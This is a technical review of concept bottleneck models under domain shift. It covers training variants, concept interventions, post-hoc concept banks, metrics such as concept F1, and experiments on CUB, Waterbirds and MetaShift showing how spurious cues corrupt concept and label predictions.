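# Concept bottleneck models under domain shift

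## How a concept bottleneck model works and what it assumes

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts a set of human-nameable concepts, such as "black wing" or "webbed feet", from an input, usually an image. It then predicts a label, such as the species of a bird, from those concepts alone. The set of concepts is called the bottleneck because all the information used to predict the label has to pass through it. The concepts can therefore serve as an explanation of the label, and a person can read which ones the model found, correct a wrong one, and see whether the label changes.

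Researchers built face-recognition and animal-identification systems of this kind in 2009, before the design had its current name, but neural networks that predict labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern networks. They found that the bottleneck reduced accuracy little or not at all on two tasks, grading arthritis from knee x-rays and identifying birds.

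A CBM learns from data in a source domain and is then used on data from a target domain. The two may differ, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or birds are photographed against a different background. Any such difference in the distribution of inputs, concepts or labels is a domain shift. Several methods now try to repair a CBM after a shift using unlabelled data from the target domain. Label accuracy is the easiest thing to check afterwards. It is harder to check whether the concept predictions have recovered too, but this matters at least as much, because a CBM with the right labels and the wrong concepts has lost its main advantage over an ordinary network.

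### From a photograph to a species

Suppose the input x is a photograph of a raven. The concept predictor, g, maps the pixels to one score per concept. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, g is Inception-v3, an existing image-recognition network that they fine-tuned to output 112 concept scores. A sigmoid function converts each score into a probability between 0 and 1, so part of the result might read (with invented numbers) "black wing 0.97, black beak 0.94, medium size 0.70, large size 0.30". The label predictor, f, computes a weighted sum of the 112 scores for each of 200 species and predicts the species with the highest sum. In symbols, ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ). Because f is a single linear layer here, anyone can look up how much "black beak" counts towards "raven".

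Training needs examples that carry three things: the image x, the true concepts c and the true label y. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, adds the error on the label to a weighted error on the concepts:

L = L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

For classification, both terms are usually cross-entropy losses, which grow as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The weight λ sets how much a concept error counts relative to a label error.

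Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and g learns separately to predict them; the two meet only when the model goes into use. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once on the full loss above. As λ goes to zero the joint model becomes an ordinary network with no interest in the concepts, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the sequential one. On the bird task the results were these:

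| Training | What f learns from | Species error | Average concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | predicted concepts | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | predicted concepts, while g is still learning | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 17.5% | – |

In this table, joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy and slightly lowers the concept error. But it also lets the label loss change the concept scores, which can cause leakage, where a concept's score carries information about the label that isn't part of the concept. An error rate based only on whether each score falls on the correct side of a threshold will not detect this leakage.

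Independent training has a different weakness. The label predictor f is trained on binary concept labels, but in use it receives the probabilities that g predicts. So f faces a shift in its input distribution even when the deployment data comes from the same distribution as the training data.

### Correcting a concept by hand

With the scores invented above, the label predictor might well predict "crow". *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair of birds to explain an intervention, which means replacing a predicted concept with its correct value so that the label prediction changes. For a black bird with a black beak, changing the size from medium to large and leaving every other concept alone may change the prediction from crow to raven. A birder who can see that the bird is large sets "large size" to 1 and "medium size" to 0, and f recomputes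 its sums and the label without any retraining.

Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models pass raw scores to f, before the sigmoid, so 0 and 1 would not mean "absent" and "present". They therefore set the score to the 5th percentile of its training values for "absent" and to the 95th for "present". They also corrected related concepts as a group, because a person asked about wing colour would name the colour rather than answer a series of yes-or-no questions. They stress that editing a concept inside the model does not show what would happen if the concept changed in the world. Swelling, for example, may accompany arthritis without causing it and still be useful to the model.

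On the knee x-rays, where the grade runs from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with a very small λ, giving it the true concepts made its predictions slightly worse. Its concept outputs did not match their names, and the label predictor had adapted to what they encoded instead. Intervening therefore also tests the model's explanation, and is a more demanding test than label accuracy.

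### Concept embeddings

One number per concept can carry too little information to predict the class when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero's group built a face-recognition task with 6 concepts and 256 classes, but six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 64 classes. Their concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector, called a concept embedding, instead of a single number.

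The construction goes as follows. A network turns the image into an internal code. For each concept i, two small layers turn that code into two vectors: vᵢ⁺, which stands for the concept being present, and vᵢ⁻, which stands for its being absent. A scoring function, shared by all the concepts, reads both vectors and puts out a probability ĉᵢ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two:

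vᵢ = ĉᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − ĉᵢ) vᵢ⁻

The label predictor takes the concatenated mixed vectors as input. If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1 but an expert knows that it is present, the expert can set ĉᵢ to 1, which changes the mixture from 0.1 vᵢ⁺ + 0.9 vᵢ⁻ to vᵢ⁺. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepare the label predictor for such corrections by making them at random during training, a procedure they call RandInt.

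Correcting a concept under domain shift is less reliable here than in a plain CBM, where a corrected concept is correct regardless of the image. This model computes both vectors from the image, so a shift that distorts the internal code also distorts vᵢ⁺. Setting ĉᵢ to 1 then selects the right vector but does not repair its contents.

### Post-hoc models and concept banks

Both designs so far need concept annotations on the training images, which few datasets have. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead start from an already trained network and leave it unchanged. The network maps an image to a feature vector φ(x). They then assemble a concept bank, a set of directions in the feature space that each represent one concept.

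Researchers can find the direction for a concept such as "stripes" in two ways. They can take 50 pairs of images with and without stripes, from any dataset, run them through the network and fit a linear support vector machine, which separates the two groups with a flat boundary. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept. If the network was trained to put images and texts into a common space, as CLIP was, they can instead encode the word "stripes" and use the resulting vector, without any example images.

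An image's score on a concept is then the projection of its features onto that direction. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, write the whole model in one line:

f(x) = W C φ(x) + b

The rows of C are the concept directions, scaled to length one, and W and b define a linear layer from concept scores to labels. Only that layer is trained on the task's labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a penalty that pushes most of the layer's weights towards zero, so that each class depends on a few concepts.

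How well this works depends on the concept bank. On a skin-lesion task, eight concepts were nearly enough to match the original network (0.947 against 0.963 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect). On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raise it to 68.0% by adding a residual term, a second linear layer that predicts the label directly from φ(x), without using the named concepts. They report that the residual mostly changes predictions where the concept part is wrong. That is reassuring about the other cases, but the concepts do not account for the answers that the residual corrects.

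A projection score is weaker than a predicted concept because it is only a length along a direction, and fitting W does not check it against the truth for the task's own images. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models (2026)* proposes calling a projection faithful if it has the lowest possible expected error against the true concepts on the task's own distribution, and argues that good label accuracy does not establish this. Newer designs name concepts even more indirectly. The method in *Concepts from Representations (2026)* extracts directions from the pretrained network's features, uses multimodal language models to name them, and then rebuilds each image's features from a small selection of them before a linear layer predicts the label.

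### What has to stay the same

All these models choose their parameters to do well on average over the source data. The choice carries over to the target if the joint distribution of input, concepts and label is the same in both:

p_source(x, c, y) = p_target(x, c, y)

CBMs typically assume that test data will resemble the training data, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They report that plain CBMs and concept embedding models are about 80% accurate on bird photographs when this assumption holds, and about 66% accurate when the backgrounds change.

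The equation can fail in more than one place, so it helps to split the joint distribution into p(c) (which concepts occur), p(y | c) (which labels go with them), and p(x | c, y) (what the resulting images look like).

Domain shift can change how the inputs look without changing the concepts. A blurred raven still has a black beak, so the errors come from g, which was trained to recognise beaks in sharp images. Shift can also change how often concepts occur. In an example from Xu and colleagues, birds whose primary colour is brown make up 19% of one domain and 17% of another. This difference is harmless by itself, but a repair method can cause harm by forcing the two figures to match.

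Concepts can also keep their individual frequencies but occur in different combinations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a set of photographs in which a wine glass usually appears with a dining table. A concept predictor trained on these photographs may have learned to detect tables instead of glasses, in which case it will miss a glass on a picnic blanket. Finally, the relation between concepts and label can change. If "water in the background" appears with seabirds in the source domain but with songbirds in the target domain, f will be wrong even when g predicts every concept correctly.

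Choi and colleagues sort shifts into two groups. Low-level shifts, such as noise, blur and pixelation, do not change the concepts, while concept-level shifts, such as a land background in place of water, change which concepts occur or occur together. Under their formal definition, a low-level shift does not change the distribution of the model's concept scores, which is a little awkward because the first failure they discuss is a low-level shift that does. The distinction works if it refers to the concepts truly present in the image, but it still depends on the list of concepts. The concept bank that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used for CIFAR-100 draws on a collection that includes image qualities such as "blurriness", and for a model with that concept, blur is a concept-level shift.

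### What data a repair may use

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together. In the version Xu and colleagues study, the source images have class and concept labels, the target images have neither, and the aim is to predict both kinds of label for the target images.

In test-time adaptation, the model is already in use, the source dataset is unavailable, and unlabelled test images arrive in batches. Choi and colleagues' method updates the model on one batch, predicts that batch, and carries the updated parameters over to the next. It also uses the mean and covariance of the source concept scores for each class, so anyone who deployed a model without saving those statistics could not run the method as described.

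Neither setting includes concept labels for the target domain, so there is no direct way to tell during the repair whether the concept predictions are improving. Researchers can check afterwards if the target images have annotations that they withheld from the method.

### Counting correct concepts

Concept accuracy, the obvious measure, is the share of all concept predictions that are correct. It overstates how well a model predicts concepts when most concepts are absent from most images, as is usual.

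If a model predicts 10 concepts for each of 100 images, and each image contains exactly one of them, then 100 of its 1,000 predictions should be "present". A model that always answers "absent" gets 900 right, so its concept accuracy is 90% even though it finds none of the concepts. A second model that finds 60 of the 100 and wrongly predicts "present" 40 times has an accuracy of 92%, only two percentage points higher.

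Concept F1 separates the two. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "present" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of present concepts that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second model has a precision and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 is 0.6. The first has a recall of zero and, by the usual convention, an F1 of zero.

Real results show the same pattern. When Xu and colleagues trained a plain CBM on skin photographs of one range of skin tones and tested it on another, concept accuracy was 94.1% but concept F1 was only 52.2%. Someone who saw only the accuracy would think the explanations were sound. Xu and colleagues report neither measure for post-hoc models, because those models do not predict concepts directly, so the comparison with them uses only label accuracy.

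### CUB and Waterbirds

Much of the evidence on these models comes from bird photographs. The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB) has 11,788 of them, covering 200 species, each labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. The labels are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows are labeled as having black wings, all crows get that label. They then kept only the attributes found in at least ten species, which left 112 concepts, with roughly one present for every nine absent.

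The vote gives all training images of a species the same concept values, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended? (2021)* describes such concepts as class-level. A raven with its beak hidden behind a branch is still labelled as having a black beak. A network could therefore score perfectly on concepts by recognising the species and outputting its list of attributes, without detecting any of them in the image. CUB's concept labels cannot distinguish such a network from one that does detect the concepts, but the knee x-ray labels can, at least in part, because radiologists graded the concepts image by image.

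Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups the species into two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, and pastes cutouts of the birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Xu and colleagues divide it so that the source has waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the target has the reverse. A classifier that uses only the background would score 100% in the source and 0% in the target. Xu and colleagues use three versions of the data: Waterbirds-2 has the two original classes, Waterbirds-200 has the 200 species as labels, and Waterbirds-CUB has ordinary CUB photographs as the source.

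Waterbirds was released without concept annotations, and different groups have added different ones. Xu and colleagues used the bird attributes from CUB, such as wing colour and beak shape. Choi and colleagues built their concepts in several ways, including from a general-purpose bank, and their examples include "grass" and "beach". The choice of concepts changes what the benchmark measures. If the concepts are bird parts, moving a duck from a lake to a forest leaves every true concept unchanged. By the definition above, this is a low-level shift, even though the whole background changes, and a good enough concept predictor would solve it. If the concepts include scenery, the same move changes which concepts occur together and reverses what the scenery implies about the label. A perfect concept predictor would then detect the forest correctly, and the label predictor would treat it as evidence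 for a landbird.

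## How a shifted input corrupts the predicted concepts

Moving a duck from a lake to a forest does not change its webbed feet, but the model's score for "webbed feet" may still fall. The concept predictor g learned from photographs in which webbed feet and water usually appeared together, and the training loss only measures whether the score is right. If water predicts webbed feet well enough, g can do well in training by detecting water.

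### Cues that accompany a concept

The cross-entropy loss on a concept is lowest when the concept's score equals p_source(cⱼ = 1 | x), the probability in the source domain that the concept is present given everything in the image, including the background, the lighting and the rest of the bird.

Suppose that half the birds in the source domain have webbed feet, and that the feet are visible in 60% of the photographs. Water appears behind 95% of the web-footed birds and 5% of the others, and in the target domain these two figures swap. With these invented numbers, three possible rules for predicting "webbed feet" would be right this often:

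| Rule | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Use the feet, and guess when they are hidden | 80% | 80% |
| Use the background | 95% | 5% |
| Use the feet, and the background when they are hidden | 98% | 62% |

Training favours the last rule because it is the most accurate on the source data. The rule is sensible there, since water is evidence of webbed feet when a log hides them, but its accuracy falls by 36 points in the target domain. A real network could do worse, because water is easier to detect than feet.

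A model can also predict a concept from a different part of the body. Because CUB's concept labels are the same for a whole species, any feature that identifies the species also predicts its beak colour. If the model relies on a crest, its score for beak colour can drop in a photograph where the crest is hidden but the beak is visible.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats an image as the product of its concepts and of "nuisances", meaning everything else that shapes it. A plain CBM must predict each concept from its internal representation, but that representation can also contain nuisances. The paper's "minimal" variant adds a second predictor, from the concept back to the representation, which should discourage extra content. This may not remove a cue like water, however. When water and webbed feet nearly always occur together, the webbed-feet concept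 predicts the water well, so there is little backward-prediction error to penalise.

### Which pixels a concept score depends on

Researchers can look for such cues without any shifted data by checking which parts of an image affect a concept's score. A concept predictor is local if, for example, the score for "black beak" depends only on the pixels around the beak. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using post hoc interpretability methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a trained model's output. They found that the concepts did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the images, and questioned whether CBMs were useful in their current form.

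That conclusion is strong for this type of evidence. The maps these methods produce are estimates, and different methods can disagree about the same prediction. Some concepts also can't be local. For example, judging whether a raven is large requires something to compare it with. CUB's species-wide labels also favor predictors that are not local, because when a bird's beak is hidden, g can match the beak label only by using another part of the picture.

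A failed locality test therefore shows that a predictor could be relying on a fragile cue, but not how much harm a given shift will do. More direct tests change the images and compare the resulting concept scores with the original scores or the true concepts.

### Scores that move when the concepts have not

Since a low-level shift leaves the true concepts as they were, a robust predictor would give nearly the same scores for a clean image x and a noisy copy x′. In a post-hoc model, the score for concept k changes by

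Δₖ = Cₖ · (φ(x′) − φ(x))

where φ(x) is again the feature vector and Cₖ the direction for concept k. Noise moves the feature vector, and the score changes by the part of that movement that lies along Cₖ. It stays the same only if the movement is at right angles to the direction. With hundreds of directions in the bank, some scores will almost certainly change.

Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how many active concepts stay the same after such a change. They used CIFAR-100-C, a version of CIFAR-100 with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, at severities from 1 to 5. For each image they compared the set of concepts active in the clean version with the set active in the corrupted version, using the Jaccard similarity:

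J = |S_clean ∩ S_corrupted| / |S_clean ∪ S_corrupted|

Suppose a clean photograph of a fox activates "fur", "tail", "pointed ears" and "forest", and a noisy copy activates "fur", "tail", "sand" and "rock". The two sets share two of their six distinct concepts, so their Jaccard similarity J is 0.33.

Their baseline is a label-free CBM, which scores a concept by the cosine similarity between the image's feature vector and that of the concept's name. Their own model places images and concept names in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, so a branching tree of concepts fits without crowding. Each concept has a cone in this space, wide for a general concept such as "animal" and narrow for a specific one. The activation of concept i is

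aᵢ = max(0, η − θᵢ / ωᵢ)

where θᵢ is the angle between the image and the axis of the cone, ωᵢ is the cone's half-width, and η sets how strict the test is. An image too far outside the cone gives an activation of exactly zero.

At severity 1, the mildest, the baseline's similarity was already as low as 0.3 on noise. If the two sets are the same size, fewer than half of the original concepts were still active. The hyperbolic model's similarity at this severity was about 0.3 higher on average across the corruption categories. It was still above 0.7 at severity 5, and the gap between the models stayed at roughly 0.35 across severities. The hyperbolic model also classified more accurately in 13 of the 15 corruption settings.

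These figures measure how much the explanation changes, not whether it is correct. A model that activated "animal" and "outdoors" for every image would have a perfect similarity of 1. Wide cones could raise the hyperbolic model's similarity somewhat in the same way, although Uyterlinde and colleagues removed roughly the most generic fifth of the concepts from the bank both models use.

The baseline may also look less stable than it is. It normally passes continuous scores to the label predictor, so the researchers had to set a cut-off to decide which concepts were active. A tiny change in a score near the cut-off can switch a concept on or off while barely changing what the label predictor receives.

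### The shift built into a concept bank

A domain shift can affect a post-hoc model before anyone deploys it, because its concept directions often come from a different dataset. Researchers often learn them from Broden, a large collection of images with concept annotations, and then apply them to their own task's images. If stripes look different in the two datasets, the direction for "stripes" may not detect them in the task's images.

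*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, measures the damage on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. The task is to classify images that contain a single object. The researchers learned the concept directions from four sets of images and tested them all on this task. They also compared a label predictor learned from the model's concept scores with a fixed rule that gives the correct class whenever the concepts are correct.

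| Images used to learn the directions | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on the task | Label accuracy, learned predictor | Label accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

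In the bottom row, the concept scores on the task were so poor that the fixed rule got only 21% of the labels right. The learned predictor still got every label right because it had adapted to the faulty scores, so checking the final labels would not reveal the problem. Neither would testing the directions on more abstract patterns, where they were 98% accurate.

The second row is odd because concept accuracy is 70% but fixed-rule accuracy is 99%. The directions in that row were almost parallel to the true ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Probably the scores still ranked the concepts correctly but the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was in the wrong place. That would be a much milder fault than a wrong direction, but concept accuracy alone does not distinguish the two.

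Schmalwasser and colleagues also replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only the label predictor. As they added more random directions, label accuracy approached that of the original network without a bottleneck. Banks of real concepts did only marginally better than random banks of the same size. Enough random projections preserve most of the information in the features, and the label predictor can use it even though the "concepts" are meaningless.

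Few real tasks have the true concepts needed for a table like the one above, so the researchers propose a warning sign that does not require them. They train a classifier to distinguish the features of the concept dataset from those of the task, measure its error rate ε, and estimate the divergence between the datasets as

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and the divergence is 0. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.6, and if it is never wrong, the divergence is 2, its maximum. The estimated divergence correlated with the generalisation error, which is the difference between a concept predictor's error on the concept dataset and its error on the task. The correlation was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a test with CUB and Broden.

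The CUB result is weaker evidence than it looks, because two datasets give only four pairings of source and target, two of which pair a dataset with itself. The concepts were also matched loosely, with "upperparts" in CUB paired with "body" in Broden, whereas the theory behind the measure assumes that a concept means the same thing in both datasets.

The training procedure may also have added to the error. The researchers took positive examples of each concept from one dataset and negative examples from the other, to imitate a task without concept annotations. A concept predictor trained this way can partly succeed by recognising which dataset an image came from, another cue that accompanies the concept.

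### Concept labels from another model

Some post-hoc models avoid the second dataset by using a vision-language model to label concepts in the task's own images. This removes the shift between datasets but introduces labelling errors. If the errors are random, they largely cancel out in training. If they follow some feature of the image, the concept predictor learns that feature. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a vision-language model that labels "boat" wherever there is water. For a linear concept predictor, the errors do no harm if

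E[(c̃(x) − c(x)) φ(x)] = 0

where c̃ is the generated label and c the true one, so that the errors are unrelated to every feature.

On Elements, a concept predictor trained on true concept labels with 25% random noise added was still 98% accurate on the true concepts. When the concept labels came from the pretrained image models CLIP and DINOv3, concept accuracy was only 56% and 58%, respectively, while label accuracy stayed at 99% or above.

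Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, gave a concept accuracy of 85%, but the fixed rule then identified the correct class only 4% of the time, barely better than guessing among 36 classes. The researchers observed that the detector was poor at finding the concepts in these plain geometric images. Much of the 85% therefore probably comes from concepts correctly labeled as absent.

One proposal is to rank labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's features. Grounding DINO ranks best, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3). Given the 4%, it would be unwise to choose a labelling model by this measure alone.

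### Transfers that work in one direction

Whether a model still predicts a concept correctly after a shift can depend on which domain it learned from first. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) tested this with artificial scenes. The model separates a scene into objects, predicts properties such as shape, colour and size for each one, and passes these to a separate program that learns logical rules. It is not a standard CBM, but its first stage does the same job as a concept predictor.

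They tested each transfer by using the model unchanged, then training a linear layer on its frozen features, then retraining the whole model on the new images. Unchanged models generally transferred poorly, so the successes below come after retraining. Retraining is an easier test than the unlabelled adaptation described earlier, because it normally uses some concept labels from the new domain.

One transfer used CLEVR, a dataset of rendered 3D scenes of simple objects, and a flat 2D version of it. A model trained on the 3D scenes collapsed completely on the 2D ones. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliance on 3D features, such as shading, that the flat scenes lack. When the transfer went from 2D to 3D, retraining produced clearly separated groups for shape and size.

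However, losing depth does not always cause a collapse. Retraining worked in both directions between another pair of datasets, dSprites (2D) and 3DShapes, and shape accuracy reached about 99% going from 2D to 3D.

A change in surface texture hurt colour prediction much more in one direction than in the other. When a model trained on plain objects was moved to textured ones, its accuracy after retraining was 91% on shape and 98.5% on size, but only 22% on colour. In the opposite direction, accuracy was about 90% on all the concepts. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a model needs training on varied textures to learn colour robustly.

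Colour was also the hardest of these concepts without any shift. With labels for just 1% of the CLEVR images, colour accuracy was again about 22%, compared with 88% for size. A shortage of labels might therefore explain part of the failure. Averaging accuracy over the concepts would be misleading, because the same explanation could be right about an object's size and nearly useless about its colour.

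The same researchers found that predictions can improve in the source domain while getting worse in the target domain. On images of skin lesions, where the diagnosis is itself one of the predicted concepts, increasing the share of labelled source images from 1% to 75% raised accuracy in the source domain from 66% to 90%. But accuracy fell from 75% to 66% on a second dataset, where the model had to tell malignant lesions from benign ones without further training.

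### From 80% to 66% on bird photographs

Xu and colleagues report that accuracy drops from about 80% to about 66% when backgrounds change, and the drop applies to both plain CBMs and concept embedding models. The 80% figure agrees with the accuracy of Koh and colleagues' joint model. The 66% figure most closely matches the Waterbirds-CUB test, in which concept embedding models classified 66.5% of the birds correctly and plain CBMs 63.9%, so the richer representation gave little protection.

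The plain CBM's concept accuracy on those same birds was 93.4%, even though it misidentified more than a third of the birds. Concept accuracy stayed high partly because it starts from such a high level. Koh and colleagues' joint model had an average concept error of 3.1%, compared with 6.6% here. The two models come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the number of wrong concepts may have doubled while accuracy fell by only a few points.

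If the list contains the 112 concepts that Koh and colleagues used, an error of 6.6% means about seven wrong concepts per photograph. The model's concept F1 was 82.1%. If this figure pools all the predictions, the model correctly identified about 17 concepts as present in each photograph and made roughly two errors for every five of these. The error rate looks low because it also counts the many concepts the model correctly marked absent. Seven errors are enough to change the predicted species when similar birds, such as the crow and the raven, differ in only a few concepts.

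Concept accuracy is also unaffected by score changes that don't cross the cut-off. If a new background lowers the score for "black beak" from 0.94 to 0.55, the prediction still counts as correct, but a label predictor that computes a weighted sum of the scores receives much less evidence for a raven. Several such changes can change the predicted species without adding any concept errors.

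## How the step from concepts to labels fails

Even a perfect concept predictor would not guarantee correct labels, because a shift can change which concepts go with which classes.

### Correct concepts, wrong labels

Suppose a label predictor separates waterbirds from landbirds using two concepts, each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent:

waterbird score = 2 × (water background) + 1 × (webbed feet) − 1.5

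In this invented example, all waterbirds have webbed feet and no landbirds do. Waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land in the source domain, and the target domain reverses this pairing. The model predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive.

| Domain | Bird | Water background | Webbed feet | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | waterbird | 1 | 1 | +1.5 | waterbird |
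| Source | landbird | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | landbird |
| Target | waterbird | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | landbird |
| Target | landbird | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | waterbird |

Concept accuracy and concept F1 are 100% in both domains, but label accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. An intervention can't help, because every concept is already correct. To get the right label for a landbird on a lake, a birder would have to enter a false background.

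The explanation still accurately describes the prediction. Anyone who looks at the weights can see that the background counts twice as much as the feet, and may suspect a problem before the shift happens.

Nothing in training rules out these weights, since either concept separates the two classes perfectly in the source domain. If f is trained on predicted concepts, it may even put more weight on the background, because the background scores are likely to be more reliable.

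### When a concept set is incomplete

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2025), in *CONDA*, the published version of their work on adapting deployed models, define a concept-level shift by two conditions:

P_con(target) ≠ P_con(source)

P_pred(target) = P_pred(source)

P_con is the distribution of the concept scores, and P_pred is the distribution of the label predictor's outputs. The second condition describes how a robust label predictor would behave. If the model's label predictor violates it, the paper counts this as a failure of that predictor.

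They call a concept set complete if some label predictor satisfies the second condition under both low-level and concept-level shifts. If none does, the set is incomplete, and changing the weights cannot solve the problem.

Taken literally, this definition is too weak, because it compares how often each output occurs but does not require the outputs to be right. A label predictor that gives every image the same score for "landbird" has the same output distribution in every domain, so any concept set would be complete, even one that contained only "dining table".

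A less trivial predictor, such as the rule 2 × (water background) − 1, can also pass while failing completely. If half the birds in each domain are waterbirds, the score is +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest in both domains. The two score distributions are therefore identical, even though accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

Choi and colleagues' condition does not imply a mapping from concept scores to labels that covers both domains, although they say it does and clearly want one. A better definition of completeness would require a single label predictor that is accurate in both. By that standard, "water background" and "webbed feet" together are complete, because the rule (webbed feet) − 0.5 is always right. "Water background" alone is incomplete, because any rule that uses it correctly in one domain is wrong in the other.

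In Choi and colleagues' preprint, the target images are transformed source images that keep their labels, so the class proportions do not change. A label predictor that is right in both domains must therefore predict each class as often in the target domain as in the source domain. But a predictor can match these frequencies and still mislabel individual images.

Completeness also has an older meaning that refers to one distribution only. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, call a distribution concept-complete if

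I(X; Y) ≤ I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The concepts C must reveal at least as much about the label Y as the input X does. In the source domain of the bird example, "water background" passes this test on its own. A developer could check a concept list on the training data, find it complete, and still have a list that cannot support correct labels after a shift.

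### Waterbirds and MetaShift without adaptation

Choi and colleagues tested a post-hoc CBM on two concept-level shifts before applying their repair. Its accuracy fell from 97.8% in the source domain to 32.0% in the target domain on Waterbirds, and from 97.9% to 84.5% on MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by which objects appear together.

The Waterbirds model scored 32%, below the roughly 50% that guessing between two classes would give. It was therefore relying on evidence that usually pointed to the wrong class, rather than only having lost useful evidence, much like the invented model above.

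A concept bank without bird concepts would explain this. If the bank contains "beach" and "forest" but nothing like "webbed feet", the label predictor has to infer the bird from the scenery. Choi and colleagues' results support this explanation. On the same shift, classifiers using the pretrained features directly did better than the concept-based one, so the features must have contained information about the bird that did not reach the label. The MetaShift drop may be smaller because a general-purpose bank describes everyday objects better than it describes bird anatomy.

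Adding bird concepts helps less than this explanation might suggest. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) gave a linear model 533 concepts for Waterbirds, including the bird attributes from CUB, and limited it to an average of ten per class. The model correctly classified 99.7% of landbirds on land and 88.3% of waterbirds on water, but its accuracy fell to 61.2% for landbirds on water and 22.1% for waterbirds on land.

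They then retrained the label predictor using only the bird-related concepts it had selected. Accuracy rose to 74.5% for landbirds on water and 35.2% for waterbirds on land, so the model still misclassified nearly two thirds of the waterbirds on land. The model scores each concept by comparing the image with a piece of text, and the score for "gull-like body" may rise when there is water in the picture. If so, deleting the concept "lake" removes the most obvious influence of the background on the label, but not all of it.

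### Deleting a misleading concept

If the weights show that a model relies on the background, a person can try setting the background concept's weight to zero, which is called pruning. This changes all future predictions, unlike an intervention on one image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried pruning on MetaShift when they introduced post-hoc CBMs. For example, a model might learn to recognise beds from photographs that usually include a cat, and then be tested on photographs of beds with dogs. They reported that people could improve accuracy on the new photographs by editing concept weights, without retraining or data from the new domain.

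Pruning can also break a model. If the water weight in the bird example becomes zero and nothing else changes, the score is

1 × (webbed feet) − 1.5

which is −0.5 for every waterbird and −1.5 for every landbird. The model now calls every bird a landbird, although the remaining concept separates the classes perfectly. The threshold of 1.5 was set for a model that could add 2 points for water. Raising the weight on webbed feet from 1 to 3 would correct the balance, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues included a rescaling step of this kind among their edits.

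Bénard and colleagues repeated the MetaShift experiment in 2026 with a sparse linear model and their own model, the Hoeffding CBM, which replaces the weighted sum with a sum of curves. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the concept scores, then breaks the ensemble down into one curve per concept. Each curve shows how the evidence for a class changes as that concept's score rises. A typical curve is flat at low scores, climbs sharply once the concept is recognisably present, and flattens again.

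They set the contributions of the misleading concepts to zero for the affected class and did not retrain. Overall accuracy on the five-class task, in percent, changed as follows:

| Source → target | Linear, before | Linear, after | Hoeffding, before | Hoeffding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed with cat → with dog | 90.6 | 76.4 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Bed with dog → with cat | 91.8 | 77.4 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
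| Table with books → with cat | 82.4 | 82.4 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Table with books → with dog | 80.0 | 78.2 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Table with cat → with dog | 82.2 | 77.2 | 82.2 | 80.2 |
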